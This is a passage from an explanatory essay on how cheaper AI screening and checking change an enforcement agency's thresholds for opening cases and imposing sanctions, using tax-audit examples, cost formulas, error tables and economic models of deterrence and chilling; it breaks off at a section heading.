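# Cheap AI Detection and the Balance Between False Alarms and Missed Violations in Enforcement

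## What does an enforcement agency trade off when it decides whom to check?

Public enforcement agencies look for breaches of the law and act on what they find. Tax authorities audit returns, customs services open containers, and environmental regulators inspect farms and factories. None can examine everything closely, so each has to choose whom to check, and each makes two kinds of error. It raises false alarms when it flags, checks or punishes people who complied. It misses violations when it never flags them, or when it checks and wrongly clears the case. Artificial intelligence and automated record matching have made it much cheaper to look for violations. Whether an agency should therefore open more cases, or change the evidence on which it punishes, depends on how the two errors relate to each other and who bears the consequences of each.

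### One case in four steps

For example, a self-employed plumber reports $60,000 of sales to the tax authority, but a card-payment company reports $72,000 of payments through the plumber's terminal. In the screen, software compares the two figures, as it does for every return on file. The gap is large enough to raise a flag, a mark that the case may involve a violation. In the follow-up check, an auditor writes to the plumber to ask for invoices and reads the answers. If the auditor concludes that the plumber hid income, the authority imposes a sanction, here the unpaid tax plus a penalty.

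Suppose the plumber had lent the terminal to a colleague for a month, and the extra $12,000 was the colleague's. The flag is then a false alarm, even though the software's arithmetic was correct. If the plumber can show a bank transfer to the colleague, the check clears him after some letters and a few lost evenings. If the transfer was in cash, the check may not correct the error, and the plumber may be wrongly penalized. The agency can also miss violations at every step. A plumber who takes only cash leaves no card record to compare, so the screen finds nothing. Another keeps the gap just below the size that raises a flag. A third is flagged, but the auditor accepts a forged invoice.

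Finding the mismatch takes the authority some computing, and checking it takes hours of an auditor's time. The check also takes the plumber's time and money and causes worry, and no agency budget records that burden. Software that finds mismatches with less computing does not automatically reduce the auditor's work or the burden on the plumber.

The authority also sets two thresholds. The case threshold is the strength of suspicion at which it opens an enquiry, and the sanction threshold is the strength of evidence at which it punishes. It makes sense to keep them separate because far more people pass the first than the second, and wrongly punishing someone does more harm than wrongly investigating them. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, an economic model of how much evidence courts should require, also distinguish monitoring from investigation. In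 monitoring, an agency commits its effort before it knows of any offence, as in a roadside speed check or a random tax audit. In investigation, it pursues only suspects, so a larger share of the people it accuses are guilty. An agency that screens every tax return and follows up the suspicious ones is monitoring first and then investigating.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the authority screens 10,000 returns, of which 500 contain a violation. The base rate, the share of cases that involve a violation, is 5 percent. The software scores each return and flags those above a cut-off, so every return falls into one of four groups.

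| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | 420 violations found for checking | 80 missed violations |
| **No violation** | 1,520 false alarms | 7,980 compliant returns left alone |

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), an article about the evidence juries should require, gives the names other fields use for the two errors. In medicine, a false alarm is a false positive and a missed violation is a false negative. In statistics, they are Type I and Type II errors.

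The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that the tool flags, here 1,520 out of 9,500, or 16 percent. The hit rate is the share of checked cases in which the check finds a violation. If the authority accurately checks all 1,940 flagged returns, its hit rate is 420 out of 1,940, or 22 percent. People often confuse the two figures. The tool wrongly flags only about one compliant person in six, but nearly four in five of its flags are wrong because compliant people far outnumber violators. The hit rate falls as violations become rarer. With the same tool and cut-off but a base rate of 1 percent, the authority would flag 84 violations and 1,584 compliant returns, and its hit rate would be 5 percent.

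### Moving the threshold

These rates come from a standard textbook set-up. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, describe a medical test whose scores form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for healthy patients is centred on 0 and the curve for sick patients on 2. The same model fits compliant and non-compliant taxpayers. Some honest returns look odd and some dishonest ones look ordinary, so no cut-off separates the two groups cleanly. Applying three of their cut-offs to the 10,000 returns, with rates rounded to whole percentages, gives the following results.

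| Cut-off score | Violations flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarms per missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 495 | 5 | 6,555 | 7% | 1,311 |
| 1 | 420 | 80 | 1,520 | 22% | 19 |
| 2.5 | 155 | 345 | 95 | 62% | 0.3 |

Lowering the cut-off reduces missed violations but adds false alarms, and the number of false alarms per extra violation found rises steeply. Going from 2.5 to 1 finds another 265 violations and adds 1,425 false alarms, or about five per violation. Going from 1 to −0.5 finds only 75 more violations and adds 67 false alarms for each.

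The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of violations flagged against the false-alarm rate. Each cut-off gives one point, and lowering the cut-off traces the curve from the bottom left corner, where the agency flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. A score no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line. A perfect score gives a curve that reaches the top left corner, where the agency flags every violation and raises no false alarms. The area under the curve measures the quality of the score. In this example it is 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen violator scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant person 92 times in 100.

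An agency can therefore improve its position in two ways. Better data or a better model raises the whole curve, so false alarms and missed violations can both fall. Changing the cut-off moves the agency along its existing curve, which reduces one error but increases the other. Cheaper screening does not raise the curve by itself, but it lets an agency score many more cases with the same imperfect model.

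Minimising the number of errors is a poor way to pick a point on the curve. An authority that flagged nobody would make 500 errors, all of them missed violations, while the middle cut-off produces 1,600. When violations are rare, minimising errors favours flagging almost nobody. The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of outcome is. Courts face the same difficulty. In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, Pardo (2026) argues that a standard of proof changes the total number of errors as well as shifting them from one side to the other. He adds that the same standard will produce different errors in different jurisdictions.

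### Two things called "the ratio"

People who argue about enforcement often speak of the right ratio between the two errors, and they may mean either of two things. One is the number of false alarms for each missed violation, which results from the score, the cut-off and the base rate together. The other is how bad one error is compared with the other, for example a judgement that wrongly fining an honest trader is five times as bad as letting a dishonest one go. Somebody has to make that judgement before choosing a cut-off.

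How often each kind of error happens is easily confused with how bad each one is. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Volokh (1997), in *n Guilty Men*, a history of the maxim, finds the number given as five by the judge Matthew Hale, twenty by the fifteenth-century chief justice John Fortescue and a hundred by Benjamin Franklin. The maxim compares numbers of people, but many lawyers have read it to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. On that reading, a juror who thinks the defendant guilty with probability *p* should convict when *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

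*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* shows that a 91 percent standard can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not just ten to one, depending on how well juries tell guilty from innocent defendants and on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose that 95 percent of 1,000 defendants are guilty and that the evidence at trial is worthless. A juror who knows the base rate is 95 percent sure of guilt in every case and convicts everyone, which results in 50 wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. If only half the defendants are guilty, the same juror applying the same standard acquits everyone, including the 500 who are guilty.

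Better evidence makes these extremes milder but doesn't remove the problem. Kaivanto and Steel take physicians' estimate that wrongly diagnosing tuberculosis is one four-hundredth as bad as missing it, and work out the best cut-off for a fairly weak test in several populations. With 50 cases per 100,000 people, their figure for the United States, the best cut-off flags about 2 percent of healthy people and catches roughly one sick person in seven. With 870 per 100,000, as in Lusaka province in Zambia, it flags 78 percent of healthy people and catches 96 percent of the sick. Although the two errors are weighted the same way in both places, there are about 40 false alarms for each missed case in the first and more than 2,000 in the second.

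Scholars disagree about what a court means when it quotes Blackstone's ratio. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, by Pi, Parisi and Luppi, treats the ratios that American courts have announced as estimates of the inputs for calculating a standard of proof. *Juries in Flux* (2026) treats them as outcomes that a state is supposed to deliver, and argues that states' own choices, such as jury size, often prevent this. The first reading is workable as long as nobody expects verdicts to show a ten-to-one ratio. It is also more useful to an agency, which can decide how bad it considers each kind of error, whereas the number of errors depends partly on how many people break the rules.

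The cost judgement is open to dispute. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Volokh quotes, objected that "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing", and the same is true for agencies that pursue both late paperwork and toxic dumping. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) challenges the priority given to avoiding wrongful convictions. It traces the maxim's rise largely to an age when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and it argues that adding up the cost of errors case by case leaves out how the whole system adapts. Most agency sanctions are far milder than death, so the historical reason for the ten-to-one ratio hardly applies to them. The argument about adaptation matters more, because taxpayers and importers also adjust to the rules they face.

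### Why no society enforces completely

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that a person breaks the law when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offences then fall when either the probability or the size of punishment rises. In the simplest version of this calculation, *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) multiplies a $1,000 fine by a one-in-ten chance of conviction to get an expected punishment of $100. A trader facing that punishment will cheat to gain $150 but not to gain $80.

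False alarms weaken this incentive because people who comply can still be punished. In the model of Rizzolli and Saraceno, the deterrent is the difference between the punishment a person expects after breaking the law and the punishment they expect after obeying it. If honest traders face a 3 percent chance of the same $1,000 fine, they expect to lose $30, and the deterrent shrinks from $100 to $70.

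On these assumptions, a government could stop nearly all violations by spending enough. Stigler remarks that with enough policemen almost every speeding car could be identified, but no society goes that far because "enforcement is costly". Beyond some point, hiring another inspector costs more than the harm that inspector would prevent. Doubling the fine while halving the chance of conviction would keep the expected punishment at $100 and save money on police. But Stigler notes that very heavy penalties for small offences remove the reason to avoid large ones, since a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000.

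Stigler also counts the defence costs of innocent people as a cost of enforcement, and he complains that agencies do not fully account for the burdens they impose on those they regulate. Their reports also don't show whether they are doing too much or too little. In the 1966 fiscal year, the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants for false labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. That is about $100 a plant and $6,000 a case, with fewer than two cases per hundred plants. The figures do not include the harm that the inspections prevented or the trouble they caused at the other 12,000 or so plants.

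### What counts as cheap detection

Becker had already allowed for technology, listing fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer control" among the things that determine how much it costs to catch offenders. The main newer tools enter the enforcement process at different points. Learned risk scores come from models that train on past cases, such as earlier audits, and rank new ones by their resemblance to known violations. They help an agency choose among cases it already holds. Image recognition applied to satellite and camera pictures increases coverage, the share of all cases that an agency looks at, by reaching places no inspector would have visited, such as an unregistered building or a remote waste pit. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software, can gather records, compare them and draft a case file or a letter. They can do part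 of the follow-up check, which until recently was almost entirely human work.

Automated data matching, which found the plumber's mismatch, is older than the other three tools and often uses no machine learning. A fixed rule compares two databases and lists the disagreements. Data matching belongs with them because flagging a case also costs almost nothing, but someone still has to find out what the disagreement means.

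## Which costs does AI lower, and how does each move the threshold for opening a case?

AI has already cut the cost of screening cases and is starting to cut the cost of follow-up checks. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is piloting an AI agent for "rote" tasks that staff do after a tax return is flagged. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) adds that older machine-learning models flag the returns before the agent starts work, and that a person makes the decision.

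A short calculation shows how each saving moves the threshold for opening a case. Enforcement deters violations and also discourages lawful activity, but the calculation leaves out these reactions and assumes that the same number of people break the rules whatever the agency does. This isolates the effect of the savings themselves.

### The rule for opening a case

Suppose the agency believes that a case has a probability *p* of being a violation. Let *V* be the value of catching the violation, *c* the cost of a follow-up check and *k* the burden on a compliant person. Leaving the case alone counts as zero. Opening it costs *c* for certain, brings in *V* with probability *p*, and imposes *k* on someone innocent with probability 1 − *p*. If the check always reaches the right answer, the expected gain from opening the case is

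*pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*k*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than

*p*\* = (*c* + *k*) / (*V* + *k*).

With *V* at $1,000, *k* at $200 and *c* at $400, *p*\* is 600/1,200, or 50 percent. The formula has no separate term for a missed violation because *V* is already what the agency gives up by not opening the case. Elkan (2001) warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on how software should make decisions when some mistakes cost more than others, that people often measure the costs of different outcomes from different starting points. Elkan gives the example of a well-known German loan dataset, whose cost table charges a bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank has the same cash after either refusal, so the two entries should match.

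The formula also leaves out the trouble that a check causes a violator. An agency that wanted to count it would open a case when *p* is above (*c* + *k*)/*V*, which raises the threshold in the example from 50 to 60 percent.

In Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, the same kind of rule appears in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a violator than a compliant person would produce the evidence in front of the agency. If *b* is the base rate, the rule above becomes: open the case when the likelihood ratio exceeds

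[(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [(*c* + *k*) / (*V* − *c*)].

The term on the left is the odds that a person complied before anyone looks at the evidence, so rare violations require stronger evidence. The term on the right compares what the agency loses by opening a case on someone innocent with what it gains by opening one on a violator. Kaplow's rule for continuing an investigation has the same form, with extra terms for deterrence and chilling.

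Kaplow points out that because checks differ in cost, an agency following this rule may rightly drop a strong case and pursue a weaker one. Suppose a case is 40 percent likely to be a violation, and one email, at a cost of $40, would settle it. The threshold is 20 percent, so the agency should open the case. Another case is 60 percent likely to be a violation, but settling it means reading a company's files at a cost of $700. The threshold there is 75 percent, so the agency should leave it closed.

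The threshold also depends on the size of the suspected violation. If *V* is only $300, a $400 check is never worth its cost, and *p*\* is above 100 percent. If the check costs $40, *p*\* is 48 percent. Cheaper checks can therefore make it worthwhile to open cases over small violations, including cases against many people whose possible offences were previously too minor to pursue.

### What cheaper checks do

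In the earlier example of a $1,000 violation, if AI cuts the cost of a check from $400 to $40, the threshold falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. The weakest cases worth opening then produce four false alarms per violation, up from one. If the agency leaves *k* out, its threshold is *c*/*V*, which falls from 40 percent to 4 percent, and its weakest cases go from 1.5 false alarms per violation to 24.

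Cheaper checks can't lower the correct threshold to zero. If checks were free to the agency, *p*\* would still be 200/1,200, or about 17 percent, because an innocent person would lose $200. An agency that ignored this burden would open a case on everybody if checks were free.

Suppose 5 percent of 100,000 people are violators, and scores follow the bell curves of the earlier example, centred on 0 for compliant people and 2 for violators. A score of *x* then has a likelihood ratio of e^(2*x* − 2). The prior odds are 19 to 1 against a violation, so a 50 percent threshold requires a likelihood ratio of 19, or a score of 2.47. A 20 percent threshold requires a ratio of 4.75, or a score of 1.78. The table gives the resulting error counts to the nearest ten.

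| Burden counted | Cost of a check | Case threshold | Cases opened | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $400 | 50% | 2,230 | 640 | 3,410 |
| $200 | $40 | 20% | 6,510 | 3,570 | 2,060 |
| None | $400 | 40% | 3,070 | 1,100 | 3,030 |
| None | $40 | 4% | 22,250 | 17,910 | 660 |

When checks become cheap, the agency that counts the burden on compliant people is right to accept nearly 3,000 more false alarms, since it also catches about 1,350 more violations. The agency that ignores this burden recovers $4.34 million and spends $0.89 million on checks, a surplus of $3.45 million, compared with $2.68 million for the agency with the 20 percent threshold. But the false alarms from the agency that ignores the burden cost compliant people $3.58 million. When the burden is included for both agencies, its programme loses about $130,000, while the one with the 20 percent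 threshold gains $1.96 million.

An agency can't tell from its average hit rate whether it is opening too many cases. With a 4 percent threshold, about 20 percent of checks find a violation, which could be mistaken for the result of a 20 percent threshold. With a true 20 percent threshold, the average hit rate is 45 percent, because most cases are well above the threshold. The agency has to look at the results of its weakest cases instead.

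### What cheaper screening does

The cost of screening does not appear in *p*\* because the agency has already spent that money by the time it has a score, whether or not it opens a case. Screening cost matters earlier, when the agency decides whom to screen.

In the example, with checks at $400 and the burden counted, the programme is worth $572,000 before screening costs, or $5.70 for each person screened. If screening costs $10 a person, the agency should not screen this population. If software lowers that cost to ten cents, the agency should screen everyone. The threshold stays at 50 percent, but false alarms rise from none to 640 because the agency now screens people it previously did not. With checks at $40, the programme is worth $19.60 a person before screening costs, so screening is worthwhile even at $10 a person. Cheaper checks therefore also make it worthwhile to screen more people.

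### What better accuracy does

A model trained on more data may separate violators from compliant people more cleanly. In the next table, the mean score of violators rises from 1 to 2 to 3, while the mean score of compliant people stays at 0. The threshold stays at a 20 percent chance of a violation, so the agency changes its cut-off score each time.

| Mean score of violators | False alarms | Missed violations | False alarms per missed violation |
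|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,880 | 4,280 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3,570 | 2,060 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2,060 | 820 | 2.5 |

Going from 2 to 3 reduces both errors, and the agency troubles about 1,500 fewer innocent people. But misses fall faster than false alarms, so the ratio of false alarms to missed violations rises. Someone who judged the agency by that ratio would wrongly conclude that it had become harsher on innocent people.

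Going from 1 to 2 instead halves missed violations but nearly doubles false alarms. With the weak score, few cases reach 20 percent, so the agency opens few. With the better score, more cases reach 20 percent and are opened, and some of those involve no violation. Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020), in *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error*, show that the same can happen in courts. In their model, a state that resets its legal standards after evidence improves may end up with more wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals, or the reverse. Earlier work had assumed that more accurate evidence reduces both.

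Whether better detection at first raises or lowers false alarms depends on what the agency would do without a score. Here the base rate is 5 percent and the threshold is 20 percent, so without a score the agency would open no cases and raise no false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel give an example of the opposite case, where the base rate is above the threshold. They consider a test for lead poisoning when 12 percent of people had it. A false positive cost $105 more than a correct negative, and a missed case cost $1,798 more than one that doctors caught. The threshold is therefore 105/1,903, or under 6 percent. With a worthless test, doctors would treat everyone as poisoned, and each improvement in the test would spare some healthy people from being treated that way.

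Cheap checks can move an enforcement agency across that line. Without a score, the agency with the 4 percent threshold would check all 100,000 people. Checking everyone can be the right policy. *Optimal Preventive Law Enforcement and Stopping Standards* (Mungan, 2018) models police stops and finds that stopping people without suspicion is more likely to be the best policy when stops cause little inconvenience, many people are attempting offences and officers are poor at identifying them. The model also supports a lower standard for a stop than for a verdict. By the same logic, a fall in *c* gives an agency reason to open cases on weaker suspicion, but not to punish on weaker evidence.

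### When staff are the limit

So far the agency has been able to make every check that passes the threshold, but real agencies have limited staff. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount has barely changed since it cut more than a quarter of its workforce the year before.

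A limit on checks works like an extra cost on each one, because opening one case means leaving another closed. If λ is the net value of the best case that the agency has to leave closed, the threshold becomes

*p*\* = (*c* + λ + *k*) / (*V* + *k*).

Suppose checks cost $40 but the agency has staff for only 2,230 of them. The first table shows that it will use them all on cases above 50 percent. Its λ is therefore $360, and it should act as if checks cost $400. Software that lets the same staff close 6,510 cases reduces λ to zero and lowers the threshold to 20 percent, even if the recorded cost of a check stays at $40.

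When checks become cheaper, a fixed budget can lead an agency to open more cases than the rule recommends. At $400 each, 2,230 checks cost $892,000. At $40 each, the same budget pays for 22,300 checks, the last of which has about a 4 percent chance of finding a violation. An agency that spent the whole budget would open almost as many cases as one that gives the burden no weight. Under the rule, it would stop after 6,510 checks, which cost about $260,000.

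A short-staffed agency may also have to choose between more checks and a better model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the gain from screening slightly more people with the gain from slightly better predictions, in programmes that look for people who need help. It uses a mathematical model and records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Screening more people usually brings the larger gain, except where the predictions explain almost nothing or almost everything about who is in need. The paper assumes, reasonably for its subject, that a false positive does no harm.

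In enforcement, that assumption can change which improvement is worth more. In the running example, doubling capacity from 2,230 checks to 4,460 finds about 850 more violations and adds 1,380 false alarms. Keeping 2,230 checks but raising the mean score of violators from 2 to 3 finds about 570 more violations and removes 570 false alarms. If false alarms were harmless, doubling capacity would be worth $760,000 after paying for the checks, and the better model would be worth $570,000. At $200 per false alarm, doubling capacity would be worth $485,000 and the better model $680,000.

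### Moving from suspects to everyone

Before screening became cheap, agencies mostly looked where they already had reason to suspect violations. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 people work in cash trades, where 20 percent break the rules, and that the other 90,000 include 3,000 violators, or 3.3 percent. Suppose also that the case threshold stays at 20 percent. In the cash trades the required likelihood ratio is 1, so the agency opens a case on anyone who scores above 1. Among the others the required ratio is 7.25, and the cut-off score is 1.99.

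With those two cut-offs, widening the search to the 90,000 finds about 1,510 more violations and raises 2,020 more false alarms. If the agency instead applies the old cut-off of 1 to everyone, it finds about 2,520 more violations and raises 13,800 more false alarms. The weakest of these flags have a 3.3 percent chance of being right, which is no better than picking people at random from the new group. The software still works correctly, but the same score is weaker grounds for suspicion in a more law-abiding population.

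A model's probability estimates fail for the same reason. Elkan derives a formula for adjusting a probability when the base rate changes. Suppose a model trained on past cases in the cash trades gives someone a 50 percent chance of being a violator. For a person in the wider group with the same characteristics, the correct figure is 12 percent, below the threshold. The correction assumes that only the base rate differs, so that violators in the new group look like violators in the old one. Tax evasion by a salaried employee probably does not look like evasion by a market trader, so the agency also needs checked cases from the new group.

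Separate cut-offs are more accurate. They produce about 3,290 false alarms and 1,810 missed violations across the whole population, compared with 3,570 and 2,060 when the agency does not know who works in a cash trade. But the agency then checks a market trader on evidence that would not lead it to check a teacher. Treating people differently by line of business is easier to defend than doing so by neighbourhood or nationality.

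### Putting numbers on *V*, *c* and *k*

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) gives real values for two of the three terms. Using internal IRS accounts, it puts the agency's average cost for an in-person audit at $6,418. For the taxpayer's cost it uses $3,198, from a survey analysis in Guyton and Hodge's *The Compliance Costs of IRS Post-Filing Processes*. If a suspected violation is worth $20,000, these figures give a threshold of 41 percent. If AI cut the agency's cost to a tenth, the threshold would fall to 17 percent. If the taxpayer's cost were left out, the same cut would lower the threshold from 32 percent to 3 percent.

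The cost of such audits is far from falling tenfold. In Boning and colleagues' figures, auditors' wages for hours spent on cases make up only a fifth of the total, and the rest is management, other staff time, buildings and technology. An AI agent that halved those hours and changed nothing else would cut the cost by a tenth and lower the threshold from 41 to 39 percent. A simple check, such as matching one payment record against one invoice, could become much cheaper, because software might do nearly all of it.

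*V* is harder to settle, even when the violation is a sum of money. Recovering $1,000 of unpaid tax takes $1,000 from the taxpayer, so the gain to society depends on how much weight the evader's loss deserves. *Optimal Tax Administration* (Keen and Slemrod, 2016) uses $1.20 as an illustrative value for an extra dollar of public money. At that value, recovering $1,000 is worth $200 if the evader's loss counts in full and $1,200 if it counts for nothing. If a check costs $40 of public money, valued at the same rate, and the burden is $200, the threshold is 62 percent when the loss counts in full and 18 percent when it counts for nothing. Most people would say that someone who hid income has no claim to keep it, which favours the lower threshold. The argument is weaker for a taxpayer who misunderstood a complicated rule.

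The burden is also uncertain, and the uncertainty matters more as checks get cheaper. Suppose the agency knows only that *k* is between $100 and $400. With checks at $400, the threshold is between 45 and 57 percent, so a rough estimate is enough. With checks at $40, it is between 13 and 31 percent, and the weakest cases may involve about two to seven false alarms per violation. Yet official measures leave out part of the burden. *IRS Taxpayer Compliance Burden*, which explains how the IRS counts the time and money people spend on their taxes, excludes psychological costs.

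An agency can also make its own checks cheaper by shifting work to the party being checked. GAO's *IRS Correspondence Audits* (2014), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers audits by mail, which then made up most IRS audits. It records concern, including within the IRS, that these audits burdened taxpayers unnecessarily. If a cheap automated letter cuts *c* from $400 to $40 but raises the burden *k* from $200 to $400, the threshold should fall to 31 percent, not to the 20 percent it would reach if *k* stayed at $200. If *k* rose to $920, the saving would no longer justify lowering the threshold.

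### Why agencies leave the burden out

An agency's budget covers *c* but not *k*, so managers who weigh recoveries against spending will open too many cases, even if they mean well. Keen and Slemrod conclude that a tax authority should generally stop short of the point where its net revenue is highest, because the costs it imposes on taxpayers are real. They add that estimates of how those costs change with enforcement are not readily available. Slemrod and Yitzhaki's *The Optimal Size of a Tax Collection Agency* gives a numerical example in which a simple comparison of costs and benefits could lead a government to commit far too many resources to enforcement.

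The law can reinforce the omission. US federal rules make agencies estimate the burden of the forms and questions they send to the public, but eCFR's *§ 1320.4 Coverage* exempts audits and investigations once the agency has opened a case file on a particular party. The official total therefore includes a questionnaire sent to a whole industry but not the demands made on one wrongly suspected trader.

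Voters may not correct this either. *The Political Economy of Enforcer Liability for Wrongful Police Stops* (Friehe and Mungan, 2019) models voters deciding how much the police must pay for stopping innocent people. In the model, they set the amount too low, and excessive stops continue.

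## How does the answer change when people respond to being watched?

The calculations so far used a fixed number of violators, whatever the agency does. In practice, some would-be violators comply because they expect a fine (deterrence), and some people who never meant to break a rule give up something lawful and useful because they fear a wrongful accusation (chilling). For example, a small importer might drop a product line that customs officers often mistake for a restricted one. With both effects included, cheaper detection also changes how much evidence an agency should require before it punishes.

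### Kaplow's model

Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, models two groups of people. One group can do something that harms others, such as dumping waste. The other can do something harmless that looks similar, such as moving clean soil at night. Each person knows what the act is worth to them, but the agency cannot at first tell the two kinds of act apart. Before anyone acts, the agency announces its coverage (the share of acts it examines closely enough to gather evidence), its fine and its sanction threshold. The evidence in each case is a single score, as in the earlier bell-curve examples, and the agency fines everyone whose score is above the threshold.

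Let *q* be coverage and *s* the fine. Let *v* be the chance that an examined violator scores above the threshold, and *w* the same chance for a compliant person. A violator expects to pay *D* = *qvs*, and a compliant person expects to pay *C* = *qws*. People go ahead only if the act is worth more to them than the fine they expect. Lowering the threshold raises both *v* and *w*, so it deters more violators but also discourages more compliant people from acting.

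The best threshold balances the two effects at the margin:

*f* × (*h* − *D*) = *n* × *g* × *C* / *L*.

The left side is the gain from lowering the threshold slightly. *f* measures how many potential violators have an act worth almost exactly *D* to them, so that a slightly higher expected fine stops them. Each one who stops spares others the harm *h* but gives up a benefit of *D*. The right side is the loss. *g* measures how many compliant people have a harmless act worth almost exactly *C* to them, so that a slightly higher expected fine stops them too. *n* is the number of people who could do the harmless act for each one who could do the harmful act, and *L* is the likelihood ratio of a case at the threshold. When the threshold falls far enough to raise a violator's chance of a fine by one percentage point, a compliant person's chance rises by 1/*L* points.

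A court standard such as "more likely than not" refers to the probability that the accused person broke the rule, which is not one of these terms. Kaplow shows that the best threshold can correspond to any probability of guilt. Weak evidence may justify a fine if a violation does great harm and few lawful acts resemble it, while even strong evidence may not if the violation does little harm and many lawful acts resemble it.

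### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people could commit a violation and 5,000 could do something lawful that resembles it. The benefits of these acts are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 in both groups. A violation does $600 of harm and the fine is $1,000. Compliant people's scores again centre on 0 and violators' scores on 2. Because the benefits are evenly spread, *f* and *g* cancel, and the agency should fine anyone whose likelihood ratio exceeds *n* × *C* / (*h* − *D*).

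At 50 percent coverage, the best threshold is a score of 1.19, and a violator is 1.4 times as likely as a compliant person to get that score. A violator expects to pay $396 and a compliant person $59. At full coverage, the best threshold is 1.83, and a violator is 5.2 times as likely to get that score. The violator then expects to pay $568 and the compliant person $34. The loss in the next table is the shortfall from an ideal in which nobody gives up a lawful act and people commit violations only when they gain more than $600. It excludes the agency's costs.

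| Coverage | Sanction threshold | Violations | Lawful acts given up | Correct fines | Wrongful fines | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 604 | 295 | 239 | 278 | $29,500 |
| 100% | 1.83 | 432 | 168 | 245 | 163 | $3,400 |
| 100% | 1.19 | 208 | 590 | 164 | 520 | $53,300 |

An agency that doubles its coverage to examine every act but keeps its old threshold does worse, even if the extra coverage is free. Violations fall by about two thirds, but expected wrongful fines for compliant people double, and the agency deters some violations that were worth more than the harm they did. Raising the threshold at the same time reduces violations, wrongful fines and the chilling of lawful activity.

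The size of this improvement depends on counting the violator's gain as a benefit to society, as Kaplow does. That makes sense for a driver who speeds to reach a hospital, but less for a firm that poisons a river to save money. If the violator's gain counts for nothing, every extra violation deterred is worth the full $600, and the agency never has enough deterrence. The best threshold still rises with coverage, but only from 0.88 to 1.08. A compliant person's risk of a wrongful fine then rises from 9.5 to 14 percent, instead of falling from 5.9 to 3.4 percent. More coverage calls for stronger evidence in both versions, but it makes innocent people safer only when there is a point beyond which more deterrence is not worth having.

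### When compliant people have nothing to give up

Earlier models ignored the chilling of desirable behavior. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* starts with such a model, in which the only alternative to the violation is to do nothing. A wrongful fine then does harm only by making compliance less attractive. The best threshold maximises the gap between a violator's chance of a fine and a compliant person's, and it lies where the likelihood ratio is 1. In the example that is a score of 1, whatever the coverage, the harm or the number of compliant people. Cheaper detection would not be a reason to change the evidence required for a fine unless it brought full deterrence within reach.

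Rizzolli and Saraceno use the same kind of model and reach a higher evidence threshold by adding the cost of punishment. Raising the threshold slightly above the level that deters most loses almost no deterrence but spares many people a costly punishment, so the best threshold is above that level. Kaplow disagrees that costly punishment always favours stronger evidence. When the chilling of lawful acts is counted, the best threshold is already above the level that deters most. Raising it further makes each act less likely to be punished but leads to more violations and more lawful acts, so the total number of punishments can go up or down.

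The case for raising the threshold as coverage grows depends on monitoring discouraging lawful conduct, so it is strongest where people can leave the activity. An importer can stop handling a product, and a surgeon can turn away risky patients. A salaried employee can hardly stop filing a tax return, but may stop claiming a deduction they are entitled to.

### More coverage or weaker evidence?

An agency that wants more deterrence can examine more acts or accept weaker evidence. In the example at 50 percent coverage, each dollar added to a violator's expected fine adds 15 cents to a compliant person's if it comes from wider coverage, and 69 cents if it comes from a lower evidence threshold. Wider coverage brings in cases of the same average quality as before, and the agency fines only the ones with strong evidence. A lower threshold adds only cases that previously fell just short, which are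 weaker than those the agency already fined.

In Kaplow's model, the one advantage of lowering the evidence threshold is that it costs the agency nothing, while coverage takes staff and equipment. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012), a longer treatment for lawyers, concludes that cheap enforcement should go with high coverage and a strict standard of evidence, and costly enforcement with low coverage and a looser standard. An agency short of inspectors has a reason to punish on fairly weak evidence because it has few other ways to deter anyone, but software that makes coverage cheap removes that reason.

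The comparison assumes that extra coverage reaches violators and compliant people in the same proportion as before. Kaplow notes that this may be wrong, because enforcers tend to look first where violations are most common. The extra cases then contain a smaller share of violators than average, which reduces the advantage of extending coverage. This happens, for example, when a tax authority that has been checking market traders starts checking everyone else.

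### Opening more cases while punishing fewer innocent people

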